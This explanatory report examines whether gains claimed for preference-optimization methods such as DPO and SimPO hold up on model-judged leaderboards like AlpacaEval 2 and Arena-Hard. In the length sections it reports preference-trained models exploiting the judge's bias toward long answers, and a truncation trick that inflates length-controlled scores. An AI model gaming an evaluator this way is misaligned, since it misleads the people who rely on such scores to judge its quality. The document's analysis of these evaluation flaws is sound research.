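# How much progress in alignment methods is real when chat leaderboards are judged by models

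## How does a chat leaderboard judged by a model work?

A chat leaderboard ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by the quality of their answers to everyday requests. Three widely cited ones, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, use a second language model as the judge, which either picks the better of two answers or grades a single answer. Since 2023, dozens of papers in one branch of AI alignment, the effort to make models behave as people want, have proposed new ways to train chat models on preferences. Most of them cite a higher score on one of these three tests as evidence for their method. How strong that evidence is depends on how the training works and what exactly the judge does.

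### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. That alone does not make it a good assistant. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-13B, which had only this training, for three examples of how central-bank bond purchases affect daily life. It answered "increasing the money supply" three times, with small additions. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to imitate example answers.

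People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. So the next stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The marks may come from people or from a model. GPT-4 supplied them for UltraFeedback, the public data set behind most of the methods discussed here. Preference optimization is training that makes chosen answers more likely than rejected ones.

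Until 2023 this usually took two steps. Developers fitted a separate reward model, which gives each answer a number, and then used reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model rested on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden score $r$. The probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

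$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. They started from the known solution of the reinforcement learning problem, which ties the best possible chat model to the reward, and solved it for the reward. The reward of an answer turns out to be $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes that answer than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term is very hard to compute, but the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that most later ones modify:

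$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The term $g(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the likelihood of an answer relative to the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

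Beta sets how closely the model stays tied to that starting point. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that the model barely moves with a large beta but can drift and over-optimize with a small one. For example, suppose training has made the chosen answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected answer a tenth as likely. At a beta of 0.5, the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.10, so further training can reduce it only slightly. At a beta of 0.1, it has fallen only to 0.49, so training keeps moving the model away from its starting point.

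The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. Quirks like this have led to many variants, and Lambert remarks that many of them change a single line of the loss. Researchers then need a test that can distinguish between them.

### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts from five older collections, which *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) lists as Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Vicuna and Koala. One prompt is a question about how the US states got their names.

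The tested model answers a prompt. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, has already answered the same prompt, and its answer never changes. A program puts the two answers into a prompt for the judge in random order, because judges tend to favour whichever answer they see first. The default judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, replies with a single token that names the better answer. The program scores the tested model using the probability that the judge assigned to each option, so a close call might count as 0.55 and a clear defeat as 0.03.

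The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all 805 prompts, expressed as a percentage. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and that swapping the tested model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%. Since March 2024, the default figure has been the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

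AlpacaEval's documentation includes a verdict on the question about state names, from a variant of the judge that also outputs an explanation. The judge chose the baseline's answer over GPT-4's, which the explanation describes as accurate but less comprehensive. The explanation lists more examples, extra categories and bold headings as strengths of the baseline's answer.

### Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

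These automatic tests are usually compared with Chatbot Arena, a site where people judge the answers. On the site, which opened in spring 2023, a visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes by pressing one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the options as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and over 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

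In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) turn votes into a ranking by applying the Bradley–Terry formula again, this time with one score per model instead of one per answer. They choose the scores that best predict all the votes. Two models that have seldom been compared directly can therefore still be ranked against each other through the opponents they share. The site previously published Elo ratings, the system used in chess, but switched because Bradley–Terry scores are better statistical estimates.

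Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 of the site's prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers dropped low-scoring topics and prompts with fewer than six of the qualities, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The resulting 500 prompts lean heavily towards technical problems.

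The judging also differs from AlpacaEval's. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. It does this twice per prompt, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Strong verdicts get more weight. In the protocol that *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) follows, they count three times, and a tie counts as half a win. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the judgments into a win rate against the baseline, and repeated resampling of the judgments gives each model a confidence interval.

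In the usual form of MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades each of a model's replies from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline model's reply. Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A model's score is the average of its 160 grades. In 2023, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. Zheng and colleagues warned that such absolute scores would probably shift more than pairwise results if the judge changed.

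### Why researchers let a model judge

Some requests, such as writing a blog post about Hawaii, have no single correct answer. Older automatic measures compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, which works badly when many different answers would be acceptable. Humans can judge such answers, but they are slow and expensive. According to the AlpacaEval documentation, 1,000 comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours with human judges, versus $13.60 and 24 minutes with its original GPT-4 judge. A full run of AlpacaEval 2 costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, so a researcher can evaluate forty trained variants for less than $400.

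Early comparisons with human judgments were also encouraging. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where both picked a winner, while two experts agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. Dubois and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.

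Those numbers come mostly from comparisons between quite different models. When two models were similar in strength, GPT-4 agreed with people closer to 70% of the time, and papers on preference optimization usually compare versions of the same starting model that were trained slightly differently. AlpacaEval's maintainers recommend it for quick checks during development but advise against using it to decide whether to release a model.

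### Judges and versions in 2026

Papers that report results on the same benchmark can now use different judges. *ξ-DPO* (2026) keeps the original setup, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge for AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4 as the judge for MT-Bench. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2 results under two different judges. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Llama-3.3 70B, an open-weight model, for most of its judging because time and token quota were limited. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses GPT-4o and warns that its scores cannot be compared with those on the public leaderboard or in other papers. It adds that the 0.98 correlation applied to the default judge and baseline, which it does not use.

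Some papers change the baseline or the prompts. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares each trained model with its own untrained version, and *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses text-davinci-003, the baseline of the first AlpacaEval. The choice of baseline matters a lot. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% on the first AlpacaEval and 23.6% on the second, which has both a stronger baseline and a new judge. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses only the first 200 of the 805 prompts to save money.

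Arena-Hard v2.0, the successor to v0.1, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). The baseline for the hard prompts is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the code uses GPT-4.1 as the default judge, while the documentation lists Gemini 2.5, with a correction for style, as the official choice. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) mainly uses GPT-4.1 and also reports scores with a length term in the Bradley–Terry fit. Other researchers still use v0.1, partly to match earlier results.

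Earlier Arena-Hard v0.1 scores have become difficult to match. *LSC-DPO* (2026) no longer had access to the GPT-4 Turbo version that produced them, so it used GPT-4.1 to judge the models that the 2024 study of SimPO, a popular variant of DPO, had released for one 8-billion-parameter starting model. Every preference-optimized model scored below the plain SFT model on both the old and the new prompts, whereas AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench had favored the preference-optimized models. This shows that a ranking of methods can reverse when the test or the judge changes, but it comes from one set of small models, so it does not show that the methods fail in general.

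### Four meanings of a real gain

Suppose a paper reports that a new method raises the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40% to 44%. Calling that gain real can mean four things, and the gain may be real in one sense but not in the others.

- The gain exceeds chance. Another 805 prompts of the same kind, or another training run with a different random seed, would again put the new method ahead. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* reports a standard error of up to 1.9 points for a single raw win rate, so four points is not a wide margin.

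- The gain comes from the method and not from tuning. Every method has settings such as beta and the learning rate, and authors may search harder for good values for their own method than for the one they compare it with. DPO itself shows how much this can matter. By Lambert's account, people needed until about autumn 2023 to find the data and settings that made it work, months after the paper came out, with the formula unchanged.

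- The gain reflects better answers and not the judge's taste. Bold headings helped the baseline win the comparison on state names. A model that learns to add them everywhere may collect more such verdicts without knowing anything more about the states.

- The gain appears outside the leaderboard, in the votes of people or on tasks with a right answer. Zheng and colleagues saw an early case of the opposite, with SFT rather than preference optimization. Training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 35.2% to 37.3%. They concluded that a small set of conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

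## What gains have preference optimization papers reported?

SimPO is a useful example because many later papers reuse its starting models, data and tests. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared this variant of DPO with DPO itself and seven other methods, and reported a lead over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard.

### How SimPO changes the loss

DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model. When the finished model answers a user, however, the reference model plays no part, and only the model's own token probabilities count. These two measures often disagree. Meng and colleagues looked at training pairs in which a DPO-trained model gave the chosen answer the higher reward. In almost half of them, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability per token. SimPO therefore uses that average as the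 reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a(y_w) - a(y_l)) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

Here $a(y)$ is an answer's average log-probability per token, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $\gamma$ is a constant called the target margin, and the other symbols mean the same as in DPO. Omitting the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%.

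Dividing by length matters because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 100-token answer totals −100 and a 300-token answer totals −300. If training compares totals, a long chosen answer starts with a much lower score than a short rejected one, and training has to inflate the long answer's probability to close the gap. Comparing averages removes the gap, because both answers average −1 per token.

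The target margin $\gamma$ sets how far the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. In one setup, $\beta$ was 2.5 and $\gamma$ was 1.4. Suppose the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.2. The reward gap is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, which is below the 1.4 target, and the loss is 0.91. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.31, and training would push the two answers apart less strongly.

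Length normalization contributed more to SimPO's gains than the margin did. On Mistral-7B, removing length normalization lowered SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's 15.1, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting the margin to zero lowered the win rate to 16.8. Meng and colleagues also tried adding length normalization to DPO. On the same model, this raised DPO from 15.1 to 21.0, so almost all of SimPO's largest lead over DPO came from a change that DPO can also adopt. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, however, it lowered DPO from 26.8 to 21.7. They attribute the difference to the training data, since chosen answers tended to be longer than rejected ones only in the data for the first model.

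### Four training setups

Meng and colleagues ran their main experiments on two models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, each in a Base and an Instruct setup. For the Base setups, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations, and then ran preference optimization on UltraFeedback.

The Instruct setups started from chat models that Meta and Mistral AI had released. Each chat model wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small preference model called PairRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer became the rejected one. The pairs therefore contained the kind of text the model itself tends to write.

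The researchers tuned the learning rate and method-specific settings for every method because they suspected earlier papers had tuned the competing methods too little.

### Gains over the starting model and over DPO

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline model. The last two rows are from the paper's appendix and come from later experiments that used a stronger model, ArmoRM, to label the data.

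| Setup | Start | DPO | SimPO | DPO over start | SimPO over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | +14.3 | +4.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | +12.0 | +3.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | +9.7 | +5.3 |
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | +6.7 | +6.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 26.0 | 48.2 | 53.7 | +22.2 | +5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, ArmoRM labels | 51.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | +16.7 | +4.6 |

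SimPO raised the score from 26.0 to 44.7, but DPO alone accounts for 14.3 of those 18.7 points. The new method's own contribution is its gain over DPO, which in every row is smaller than the total gain from preference training. Across the four main setups, DPO added 10.7 points on average and SimPO another 5.0.

Preference training alone does not guarantee a large gain. On Llama-3-Instruct, the older method SLiC-HF scored only 26.9 and ORPO 28.5. The closest competitor, R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO, scored 41.1.

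SimPO's advantage was less consistent on the other two benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, it beat DPO by 4.7 to 7.5 points in three setups but by only 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct. On MT-Bench, scores barely differed between methods. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-3-Instruct scored 8.1 before preference training and 8.0 after either DPO or SimPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that small differences on MT-Bench may be random because it has so few questions.

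In one of their examples, the prompt was how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite. Mistral-Base trained with DPO answers with six numbered points, while the version trained with SimPO groups its advice under three headings. The researchers considered the SimPO answer better structured and easier to read.

### Better labels and the Gemma result

Changing the labels had a larger effect than changing the method. When ArmoRM replaced PairRM as the labeller for Llama-3-Instruct, DPO rose by 7.9 points and SimPO by 9.0. DPO scored 48.2 with the better labels, while SimPO scored 44.7 with the old ones. Some of SimPO's rise may reflect new settings, since $\beta$ went from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3. With the better labels, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5, and SimPO led only after the correction for length, because its answers were shorter.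 Meng and colleagues themselves concluded that differences between methods shrink when the starting model and the data are good.

The paper's highest score, 72.4, came from training Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google with 9 billion parameters. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.0, and Claude 3 Opus scored 40.5. The same training moved Gemma from 36th place to 25th on Chatbot Arena. ArmoRM had labelled the data for this model too, and DPO on those data reached 67.8. Comparing 72.4 with older DPO scores therefore mixes the effects of the starting model, the labels and the method.

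### What happened to mathematics

The appendix also covers six tests with fixed answers. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, generally rose. For Llama-3-Instruct, they rose from 51.7% to 59.0% with DPO and to 60.7% with SimPO.

Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, often fell sharply. Llama-3-Instruct fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO, and Llama-3-Base fell from 46.3% to 38.7% with DPO and 31.5% with SimPO. On Mistral-Base, however, the score rose from 28.1% to 38.5% with KTO and 42.2% with ORPO. Meng and colleagues mention the training data, the settings and a mismatch in prompt formatting as possible causes of the losses.

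After users reported weaker results on tests like GSM8K, the researchers retrained Llama-3-Instruct at three learning rates and tested it on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt.

| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
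| Learning rate 1e-6 (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The first 18.6 points gained on AlpacaEval 2 came with almost no loss in mathematics, but the next 9.1 came with a drop of nearly 20 points on GSM8K. A team that tunes only for the leaderboard will choose the settings in the last row, which the released model uses, so part of the published score comes from accepting losses in other abilities. Adding an SFT term to SimPO's loss raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% on the test with worked examples but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4. Gemma did not show this trade-off, and its GSM8K score stayed close to 88% after either DPO or SimPO.

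### Claims made in 2026

Several papers from 2026 modify SimPO's margin. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constant with a value for each pair, which it estimates by training a second model to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the paper claims a lead of up to 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 over methods with no more settings to tune than IRPO. That is the gap in raw win rate on Mistral-Instruct, 38.1 against DPO's 22.7, and IRPO's answers there were twice as long as DPO's. With length control, the lead was 2.7 points, 28.1 against 25.4. Against SimPO, which has an extra setting, the better version of IRPO won one of four length-controlled comparisons. IRPO's advantage over SimPO is more in tuning time, since Jang and colleagues estimate that a full search over settings takes 11 hours, compared with 27 for SimPO.

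*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RMiPO, which also sets a separate margin for each pair of answers. It measures how much the prompt raises the probability of each answer and uses a smaller margin when the chosen answer is clearly more relevant. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMiPO scored 49.1, which was 8.8 points above DPO but only 0.6 above SimPER, a method from 2025. In the other three setups, it scored 0.3 points above, 0.1 below and 0.8 below the best competing method. Changing the permitted range of the margin moved RMiPO's score between 47.5 and 50.4.

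The older scores in that comparison appear to come from the SimPO paper. Liao and colleagues describe tuning every competing method, but all 72 results they list for DPO, SimPO and four other methods match the SimPO paper's main table to the decimal. The results match even for two methods on Llama-3-Base where that table disagrees with the paper's appendix. RMiPO's lead over DPO is therefore probably measured against training runs from 2024.

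*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) introduces DPOP, which adds a third answer to each preference pair, the one the reference model would give. DPOP penalizes this answer whenever the model being trained still assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one. On AlpacaEval 2, the only benchmark Sun reported, DPOP scored 78.22 with Gemma-2-9B-it, compared with 74.90 for the best competing method and 66.90 for DPO. Sun also ranked DPOP's settings by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, which favours lucky runs. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best setting beat SimPO by 2.3 points, but the fifth-best scored 0.5 points below SimPO.

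*LSC-DPO* adjusts beta during training so that the loss stays sensitive to the preference pairs, and reports beating DPO by 3.5 points on one model and 4.9 on another. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* makes the more modest claim that its method, UIDPO, performs comparably to SimPO. UIDPO favours answers in which the amount of information per token varies widely overall but changes smoothly from one token to the next. It trailed SimPO by 2.9 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and led by 2.4 with Llama-3.3 70B. The paper estimates the random error at about 2.5 points.

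*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) departs further from the usual setup by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a different preference data set, HelpSteer3, and using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The next table lists these results, again as length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Only scores within a row can be compared directly, because judges and training data differ.

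| New method | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO, length-normalized | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.0 | 43.5 | 41.3 |
| RMiPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 49.1 |
| DPOP | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.84 | 44.01 | 46.35 |
| UIDPO, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 51.9 | 49.0 |
| LSC-DPO | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 19.2 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| LSC-DPO | Qwen3-8B after SFT | 17.2 | 16.8 | 22.1 |
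| Uncertainty-normalized DPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.39 | 15.30 | 21.62 |

SimPO's lead over DPO varies widely in these later comparisons. On Llama-3-8B after SFT, it was 3.8 points in the original paper and 0.5 in *LSC-DPO*. In the last two rows, SimPO trails DPO. SimPER's ranking is just as unstable. Liao and colleagues put it 3.8 points above SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Jang and colleagues put it 6.3 points below. Even without further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a length-controlled win rate of 26.0 in the SimPO paper and 22.9 in *IRPO*, both with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and that 3.1-point difference is larger than some of the leads claimed for new methods.

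The choice of starting models has changed little since 2024. Among nine papers from 2026, five (the four in the table and *S-SPPO*) train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two more, *LSC-DPO* and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), start from the Llama-3-8B base model after SFT. At least six of the nine use UltraFeedback prompts. The shared setup makes papers easier to compare, but many of the reported wins come from the same narrow case. A method can win several of these comparisons because it happens to suit this model and these prompts.

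*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reported small gains from adding a regularization term to length-normalized DPO. The term raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.7 to 1.9 points when training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT. On the first version of AlpacaEval, plain DPO still scored slightly higher on two of the three models.

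## How much do judges reward length, and does length control correct it?

Adding one sentence about length to the prompt can move a model's AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 20 points. Dubois and colleagues ran several models on the 805 prompts with no extra instruction, with the instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with a request to be concise while keeping all necessary information. The table gives raw and length-controlled win rates, in percent. The GPT-4 Turbo version tested is also the baseline model, so it scores 50 by definition when it gets no extra instruction.

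| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Usual: raw | Usual: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Length control cut GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41.4 points to 9.7, and Mixtral's almost to zero. Even with length control, Claude 2.1 gained 5.0 points from the verbose prompt, which equals SimPO's average lead over DPO in the four main setups of the SimPO paper.

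Length control also changed the order of the leaderboard. In March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO and submitting the best of 16 answers to each prompt had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 1,388 for Claude's. With length control, Claude led by 40.4% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on preferences, and suggest that these models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

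### Length and verdicts in newer models

Most studies from 2026 still find that longer answers score better. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) repeated the prompt experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on 406 clinical scenarios. Answers to the "detailed" prompt were three to four times as long as answers to the "concise" one, and both models' scores rose with length. The benchmark scores answers against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to meet one. Asking for detail also changes what an answer contains, so part of the rise may reflect better answers.

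In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and 3.00 places better in six-turn conversations. These figures come from comparing answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and are adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, controlled length before judging instead of afterwards. Four models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. A program then counted the words in each summary and asked for rewrites until the length was within 10% of a target. The longer summary's share of wins fell to about 57%, and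 the average length gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. The study has no human labels, so there is no way to tell from it whether the longer summaries deserved to win.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that length had almost no effect on judges' verdicts. They tested 21 judges, including frontier models from spring 2026, on MT-Bench comparisons. The correlation between length difference and verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge. They limit this result to the one set of judging instructions they used.

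A correlation of this kind exaggerates the effect of length if the stronger models in the sample also write more, and hides it if the weaker models do. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in reward models and proposes a remedy. A language model rewrites an answer to change one property, such as its length, and then rewrites the result to change that property back. The method compares the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one with the original, so side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos, appear in both versions and tend to cancel out.

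### How length control works

Length control leaves the answers as they are and adjusts the score. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It adds up three terms and converts the sum into a probability with the same function $\sigma$ that appears in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

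Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline model and $x$ the prompt.

- The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term starts from the difference between the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, and divides it by $s$, the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts. The function tanh then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so extra length soon stops adding much. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly verdicts on this model follow length.
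- The instruction term allows for the fact that some prompts are harder for the baseline than others. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$, and the $\psi$ values set how much it matters for each model.

A joint regression over all models on the leaderboard first estimates the difficulty of each prompt. Those values are then held fixed while a separate regression for each tested model estimates its $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ from the 805 verdicts. Adding a new model therefore does not change the scores of earlier ones.

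To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and averages what remains over the prompts:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

Suppose the model term is −0.5, the length coefficient is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The sum is then 0.11, and the predicted raw win probability is about 53%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.5 and the probability is about 38%, so a model that looked slightly better than the baseline is clearly worse at equal length. If its answer had been one standard deviation shorter, the raw probability would have been 25%, and the correction would have raised it to the same 38%.

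Like the raw score, the corrected score is symmetric, because every term in the regression changes sign when the tested model and the baseline trade places. The regression could also include other features, such as the presence of lists. Style control on other leaderboards works similarly.

Developers could exploit length control by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaving only its best ones at full length. Nearly all the model's losses would then be on very short answers, and the regression would attribute them to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large length coefficients, so that the model term accounts for more of the losses. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

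They also tested two simpler corrections. The first averages two win rates, one for prompts where the tested answer is longer and one for prompts where it is shorter. Under this correction, the truncation trick gained 40.8 points. The second divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. It resisted truncation better than length control did, but it was more sensitive to verbose and concise prompts, and its result no longer has the properties of a win rate. Length control is still in use. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO, reports both raw and length-controlled scores from the official procedure.

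### When a longer answer is better

Length control assumes that extra length sways the judge without making the answer better. This is reasonable when the extra words are padding, but wrong when an answer is longer because it contains something the user needs.

Suppose half the prompts ask about medicines. On the other prompts, a tested model writes answers as long as the baseline's and wins 50% of the time. On the medicine prompts, it adds a paragraph about dangerous interactions, and the judge prefers its answer 70% of the time, so its raw win rate is 60% overall. If we ignore the instruction term and the penalty on the length coefficient, the length term accounts for the model's whole advantage. The corrected win rate is therefore 50%, which gives the model no credit for the warnings. If the added paragraph were filler and the judge preferred the answer just as often, the regression would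 have the same data and give the same result.

Only a different kind of test can separate these cases, and Soumik (2026) built one in *Judging the Judges*. In 50 pairs of answers, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with no new facts. In 25 more pairs, one answer was complete and the other broke off after about 40% of the text. A judge that scores content should give the padding no credit or mark it down, and should prefer the complete answer.

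All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases, but they disagreed about padding. Soumik scored each judge by the share of padded answers it preferred minus the share of short ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, at −0.12. Length control therefore probably removes a good deal of undeserved credit when Llama is the judge, but is more likely to remove credit for content when GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 is. The samples are small, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, and Soumik did not test GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's default judge.

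More content is not always better either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that compare answers about images. When the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When it was the wrong choice in half the pairs, they did only slightly better than guessing.

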